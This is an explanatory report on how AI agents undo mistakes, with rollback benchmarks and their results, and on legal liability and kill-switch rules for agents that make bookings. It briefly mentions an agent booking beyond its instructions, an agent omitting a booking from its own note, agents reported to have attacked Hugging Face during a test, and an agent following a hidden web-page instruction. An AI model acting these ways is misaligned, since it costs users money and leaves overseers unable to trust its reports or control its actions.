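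They tested it on MettleBench, their set of 82 engineering tasks, each with 5 to 12 requirements. After each failed submission, the agent learned only the first requirement it had missed. A run ended when it failed the same requirement five times in a row. The table gives the average share of tasks completed over three sets of runs.

| What the agent does after a failure | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 mini |
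|---|---|---|
| Continues from where it is | 62.2% | 33.7% |
| Starts again, with notes on earlier attempts | 78.0% | 43.1% |
| Continues, while a monitor blocks unsafe actions | 34.1% | 36.2% |
| Returns to a checkpoint it chooses (AgentRewind) | 87.8% | 51.2% |

On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a separate set of 89 command-line tasks, AgentRewind completed 83.1%, compared with 78.7% for continuing and 70.8% for starting again. Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 failed runs and retried each from the same point. Agents that could go back completed 30% of them, compared with 8% for agents that could only continue.

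With part of AgentRewind switched off, so that it restored the model's context but not the files, the agent's memory no longer matched the files. GPT-5.4 then completed only 43.9% of the MettleBench tasks, fewer than it did without rewinding at all. An agent that rewinds after booking a hotel room has much the same problem, since AgentRewind can't undo network requests or calls to outside services. The model may mention the booking in the note it writes, but it may also leave it out.

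*WebRollback* (2025) uses a simpler method, in which a web agent returns to the address of an earlier page. The agent decides when to go back and which page to choose. On two sets of web navigation tasks, agents that could go back got better results than agents that could only go forward, both with unmodified models and with models trained to use the method. The method doesn't need a resettable website, because an agent can load an earlier address on any site. But it restores only the agent's place on the site. Going back to the booking form doesn't cancel a booking, for example, and the paper acknowledges that many real actions are much harder or impossible to reverse.

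An agent could also try to undo its mistakes with ordinary clicks and typing. Bang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Recovery*, present RETRACE, a method for measuring how well agents do this:

1. Take a run in which the agent succeeded, and keep it only if its recorded actions succeed again in three replays.
2. Replay the run up to some point, then have the agent deliberately go off course.
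3. Let the agent try to get back.
4. Replay the rest of the original actions. The recovery counts only if they complete the task and the screen at the recovered point matched the original.

The replay can reveal changes that a screenshot doesn't show, such as an altered settings file. But it requires a test computer that researchers can reset and run repeatedly, so it can't be used on a live hotel site.

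Bang and colleagues tested agents on two sets of computer tasks, OSWorld and WindowsAgentArena, and found that agents that weren't told to recover rarely did. On OSWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recovered in 27% of cases when it could take two steps and in 6% when it could take ten, perhaps because it used the extra steps to continue the task. Telling agents to return to a particular earlier state raised their success rate by about 18 percentage points on average across both sets.

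Better recovery didn't clearly lead to more completed tasks. In a further test on OSWorld, one model detected mistakes and chose where to return to, and the agent then tried to get there by itself, without a reset:

| Agent | Tasks completed without recovery | With recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.3% | 71.8% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 54.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 38.8% | 41.6% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 17.3% | 15.7% |

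These are averages of two runs, and the differences are about the same size as the variation between runs. The two agents that got worse were also poor at recovering. A failed recovery can do harm because the agent may assume the recovery worked. One agent kept scrolling for a font in a menu that was no longer open.

Restoring the test computer exactly worked better. Bang and colleagues took 83 tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed, reset the computer and replayed the saved actions up to a chosen point. The agent succeeded more often when it resumed partway through than when it started from the beginning, especially if it had only one or two attempts. On a real website, replaying saved actions could submit every earlier form again, so this method suits only test environments.

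### How many systems offer recovery

*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works related to agents that keep information between tasks. Only 27, about 6%, offered any way to roll something back. Ding and colleagues distinguish between rolling back an agent's internal state, its workflow and its external effects, and found that rollback of external effects was even rarer. They describe their collection as a map of the field, not a complete count.

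*Exercised, Rarely Recovered* (2026) instead examined public reports on 50 agent harnesses and similar systems:

| Recovery method | Of 38 systems in practical use | Of 12 research systems |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint and resume | 37 | 5 |
| Retry or time limit | 38 | 11 |
| Rollback or undo | 34 | 8 |
| Compensation | 2 | 6 |

Rollback is much more common among these products than in the works Ding and colleagues surveyed, probably because many of the products can restore files or sessions, while most of the surveyed works are about other topics. Only two of the products have compensation, the method that the duplicate hotel booking needs, and neither reached the study's highest level of evidence.

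Websites could make recovery easier. *Tracking State Footprints* (2026) proposes that they accept an identifier for the agent's whole task and, on request, reverse everything connected to that identifier. They could also make changes tentative until the agent confirms them. A hotel might hold a room for ten minutes, so an unconfirmed duplicate booking would expire. A third proposal is to let an agent attach a condition to a change, which would close the gap between rechecking booking 881 and cancelling it. These are ideas for future systems, and websites would have to redesign their services to support them.

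*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that users may supervise their agents less carefully if they expect somebody else to reverse the mistakes. The burden would then fall on whoever runs the recovery service. At the hotel, staff could have to handle more cancellations, and rooms could stand empty because a guest's agent had booked them twice.

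## Legal duties and responsibility for mistaken purchases

Few laws mention AI agents that shop or make bookings, and the laws and bills about logs and stop controls mainly target riskier systems. Older rules on contracts, consumer sales and payments therefore usually decide who bears the loss when a user can't cancel an unwanted order or has to pay to cancel it.

| Rules | Status in late 2026 | Effect on an ordinary booking agent |
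|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk systems | Adopted, but not yet applicable | Usually none |
| US kill-switch bills | Pending | None unless Congress passes them |
| NIST guidance and Singapore's agent framework | Voluntary | Only if a company follows them |
| UNCITRAL's model law on automated contracts | A template for national laws | Only where a country has enacted it |
| US state laws on electronic transactions | In force | Apply to the contract with the website |
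| EU consumer and payment law, US card rules | In force | Can reverse some orders or payments |
| The agent provider's terms | Apply between provider and user | Google's put the risk on the user |

### Logs, oversight and stopping under the EU AI Act

The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires logs and human oversight only for *high-risk* systems. These are AI systems in regulated products such as medical devices, and systems for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III. National Law Review gives employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure as examples of those uses. Shopping and hotel booking aren't on the list. A browser agent built for shopping could become high-risk if a company used it to screen job applicants, and the company might then take on the provider's duties too, because it had changed the system's purpose.

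Four articles bear on logging and stopping:

- **Article 12** requires that a high-risk system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* gives three purposes for these logs: identifying risks and major changes to the system, monitoring it once it is on the market, and monitoring its operation by the organisations that use it.
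- **Article 14** requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.
- **Article 19** requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise.
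- **Article 26** covers *deployers*, the organisations that use the system. They have to assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system, and keep the logs they control for at least six months too. A guest booking a private holiday isn't a deployer.

The EU had planned to apply these duties from 2 August 2026. Six days before that date, an amending regulation took effect and postponed them, as Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

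Even if a high-risk agent met all four duties, its records might not be enough to settle a dispute. Zhao points out that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim about an agent. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that ordinary system logs are not enough for high-risk work shared between people and AI, because many failures come from unclear delegation or weak oversight. In the hotel example, a complete log of tool calls and errors could still leave out what the guest had delegated.

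It is also unclear what a "safe state" would be for an agent that makes bookings. Stopping before the old room was cancelled left the guest with three rooms, which was safer than having none but cost more. None of the four articles requires anybody to repair what the agent did before it stopped.

For now, an EU user who wants an agent's log can try requesting it under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, normally within a month. That data probably includes much of the log, but a provider can't supply entries it never made or has already deleted.

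### The US kill-switch bills

Two bills in the US Congress deal with shutting down AI systems. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' attack on Hugging Face.

The text of the US House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) covers AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million. The company must also offer the system to others and have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security would require such companies to be able to:

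- stop the model from producing output,
- end users' access to it,
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and
- shut the system down.

Companies would have to report a "covered incident" within 15 days of learning of it. The department could then order a proportionate response. The company would have to preserve the model and its *telemetry* (data about its operation), notify users where practicable and confirm that it had complied, which officials would check through an audit or inspection. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, but would have to obey the order in the meantime. Penalties could reach $2 million a day, or $20 million for violating the rules on emergency orders.

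The bill defines a covered incident to include unintended conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Reaching that sum would take several hundred thousand duplicate hotel bookings. But the bill also covers a system that pursues a goal its developer or operator didn't intend, and it sets no minimum damage for such cases. Read literally, that could include a booking agent that follows a hidden instruction on a web page.

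The bill would do little for the user in such a case. Stopping the model doesn't cancel a booking that the hotel has already received or a job waiting in another company's queue. The bill also creates no general duty to keep logs. Its duty to preserve telemetry begins with the order, and by then a provider may have deleted the relevant entries.

According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November 2026, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the term ended in early January. The article also discusses whether the bill would have applied to the Hugging Face attack. That attack began during a structured test with an unreleased model, but the bill excludes incidents in such tests and covers systems that companies offer to others.

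Republican Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require advanced models sold in the United States to have a kill switch, and would let the companies decide when to use it. On 16 September 2026, Kennedy asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. Rand Paul blocked it, as Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports. Paul argued that an open-ended requirement could apply to search engines and medical software, and proposed a committee to study the risks first. Kennedy rejected the proposal as a further delay.

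Another objection is that a shutdown could disrupt important services that depend on the model. The House bill would partly address this by having the department consider the risk to critical infrastructure and milder steps, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or switching to an earlier version.

It is less clear who should decide. IT Brew asks whether the vendor or the customer's head of IT should control the switch when AI is part of business software. Under the House bill, the department would give the order and the company would carry it out. A travel agency that relied on the model would be notified, if practicable, but would have no part in the decision.

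### Voluntary frameworks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes voluntary guidance on AI. Two of its recent drafts add little on logging or stopping agents. According to Zhao, AI 300-1 covers only the documentation of datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work, and AI 200-2 is about evaluation.

NIST's older AI Risk Management Framework, from 2023, is more useful here. It recommends that organisations have a way to override or deactivate a system that doesn't perform as intended, and make somebody responsible for doing so. It also recommends that monitoring plans cover incident response and recovery. But it doesn't specify how quickly a stop should work, which actions to log or how to reverse a purchase.

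Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, from January 2026, recommends monitoring agents after deployment, having procedures for taking a malfunctioning agent offline, and getting human approval at important points, such as before irreversible actions. Human approval would suit the hotel task well, since the agent would ask before cancelling the old room. The framework is voluntary and doesn't specify who pays if a company ignores it.

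Singapore also hosted the meeting that led to the *Singapore Consensus*, a separate scientific report by Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026). Its companion report on agents has ten principles, including traceable identity, auditability and interruptibility. The companion report warns that the evidence behind the principles varies and that no party can make agents reliable on its own.

### Contract rules for mistakes by software

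Two versions of the hotel task help show who has to pay for an unwanted order. In both, the free-cancellation deadline has passed, so each new booking costs €240.

- **The agent exceeded its instructions.** The user asked for one new stay on 14 May, and the agent booked two.
- **The user gave a wrong instruction.** The user typed "14 May" but meant 14 June, and the agent booked one room for 14 May.

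In the United States, the starting point is usually the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that 49 states have adopted. It allows software to form a contract even if nobody reviewed its actions. A user therefore can't escape an agent's mistaken second booking just because no person clicked the button.

A rule in Section 10 of the UETA protects an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with somebody else's software, such as a shopper who types 100 instead of 10 on a seller's website. The shopper can avoid the order if the website gave no chance to prevent or correct the error. The shopper must also tell the seller promptly, take reasonable steps to return anything received, and not have benefited from it. The seller can't remove this protection in its terms.

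The rule fits neither hotel case well. When the agent exceeded its instructions, the software made the mistake, not the individual. The official comment to section 10 treats such a mistake as a system error and usually leaves it to the general law of mistake. When the user gave a wrong instruction, an individual did make the mistake, but while dealing with their own agent rather than the hotel's software. The user could argue that the agent only passed the wrong date on to the hotel. The hotel would reply that its review page displayed the date, and a court would have to decide whether a page that only software processed gave the *individual* a chance to correct the error.

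Under the general law of mistake, US courts rarely release people from contracts because of their own mistakes. They may do so if the other side had reason to know of the mistake or if enforcing the contract would be unconscionable, but not if the mistaken person bore the risk. To contest the duplicate booking, the guest can point out that one account made two identical bookings 36 seconds apart. The hotel can reply that families often book two rooms, and that a user who knew agents make mistakes accepted the risk. In the wrong-date case, the hotel had no reason to suspect a mistake.

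Under Section 10, if the parties have also agreed on a procedure to detect errors and only one of them follows it, that party can avoid the effect of an error that the other would have detected by following it. Hotels ordinarily have no such agreement with guests who book on their websites. But suppose a hotel, in its terms for agents, required an idempotency key with every booking and promised to check it. A guest whose agent sent the same key twice would have a good argument against paying for a duplicate that the hotel failed to catch.

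The UN Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, so both hotel bookings would count as the user's. However, the other party can't rely on an action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known this.

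The duplicate purchase might meet the second condition for the same reason as under US law. The first condition is harder to meet, because agent providers warn users about unwanted purchases. The purchase with the wrong date meets neither condition, because the agent did what the user had asked.

### The EU right to withdraw

Under EU law, a consumer can withdraw from most distance contracts within 14 days without giving a reason, so for many goods bought online, no one has to decide whose mistake it was. For goods, the period normally runs from delivery. If an agent orders two kettles instead of one, the user can return the extra kettle for a refund, whether the agent misread the request or the user typed the wrong number. The user may have to pay for the return.

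Since 19 June 2026, EU rules have also required websites to provide an online withdrawal function for contracts that consumers make there, if they have a right to withdraw. The seller must acknowledge the withdrawal and state its content, date and time. The user can get this acknowledgement without any record from the agent, and it is good evidence if the refund doesn't arrive.

The right to withdraw from an online purchase has many exceptions, including hotel bookings, car hire and leisure services for specific dates. Many of the bookings people might give to an agent therefore have no statutory cooling-off period. A hotel guest then depends on the hotel's cancellation terms, its goodwill or the law of mistake. The United States has no general right of withdrawal for online purchases.

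### Card disputes

When a customer disputes a payment, the bank often checks whether they authorised it, which is different from whether they wanted the order. Giving the agent the wrong date doesn't make the payment unauthorised, so the user would probably lose a dispute on that ground. It is less clear whether the user authorised the duplicate payment.

**US debit cards.** Under the official commentary on the federal rules, Regulation E, a cardholder who gives their card to somebody who then spends more than agreed is fully liable until they notify the bank that this person no longer has permission. If courts treated an AI agent the same way, the user would have to pay for both rooms unless they had notified the bank before the second booking. The comparison isn't exact, because an agent isn't a person in law, although the company providing it may be.

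**US credit cards.** A cardholder is liable for at most $50 of unauthorised use, but this limit doesn't apply to use by somebody with actual, implied or apparent authority. The hotel received a valid login and perhaps a saved card, so it had good reason to believe the guest had authorised the booking. Cardholders can dispute certain billing errors within 60 days of the statement.

Under EU payment rules, the bank must refund an unauthorised payment. If the customer denies authorising it, the bank must prove that it was authenticated and correctly recorded. A record that somebody used the card isn't always enough to prove consent. Customers must report the payment without undue delay, and within 13 months at the latest. An agent provider that keeps logs for only six months may have deleted the evidence before that deadline. A signed payment mandate, if the bank keeps it, could still show the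 limits the user accepted.

Card networks such as Visa and Mastercard have their own dispute categories, including one for duplicate charges. That category usually covers a single purchase that the seller charged twice. It may not help a guest whose agent booked twice, because the hotel could show two reservations, each with its own number and payment.

### The provider's terms

The user could also try to recover the money from the agent's provider. Google tells users of Chrome's auto browse that they are responsible for Gemini's actions during a task, including mistakes and unexpected purchases. It also advises users to monitor important tasks, which would make it harder for someone who left the agent unattended to blame Google.

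Google's warning doesn't determine whether the guest owes the hotel money, since the hotel isn't a party to it. It may not settle Google's liability to the user either, because consumer law in many countries restricts terms that unfairly exclude a company's liability. A user whose agent exceeded its instructions has a better case than one who typed the wrong date, but proving a defect could cost more than the €240 room.

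New liability laws help only a little with mistaken purchases. A California law in force since January 2026 bars companies and users from arguing in their defense that an AI caused the harm autonomously, but the claimant still has to prove the rest of the case. The EU's revised product liability directive will cover software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only for injury, damage to property and loss of data, so it will not cover an unwanted hotel bill.

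### Which records decide each case

The two hotel bookings for 14 May may look identical in the hotel's system. The difference between the cases lies mostly in what the user asked for and approved:

| Record | Agent exceeded its instructions | User gave a wrong instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction and limits | "One new stay" shows that the second booking went too far | "14 May" shows that the agent did as asked |
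| Agent's action records | Show a second submission after a timeout | Show that the agent entered the date it received |
| Approval requests and answers | Show whether the user accepted a second booking | Show whether the user had a chance to notice the date |
| Hotel's log and booking pages | Show whether the hotel had reason to suspect a duplicate | Show whether there was a review page |
| Messages to the hotel and bank | Show how quickly the user objected | Show how quickly the user objected |

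An approval can weaken the user's case even when the agent made the mistake. If the harness had asked for approval before the second submission and the user had clicked "Yes", the provider and the hotel could argue that the user wanted two rooms. Their argument would be much stronger if the request had warned that the first booking might have gone through, so a harness should save the text it displayed along with the user's answer.

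The provider usually holds the most important records, although the user may be claiming against it. Users can protect themselves by saving the original conversation, the confirmation emails and a screenshot of the bookings before anyone cancels one. They should also tell the hotel and the bank about the mistake in writing as soon as they notice it, because several of these rules require prompt notice. The hotel has two valid bookings, and without the original instruction the guest may have no way to prove that they asked for only one.
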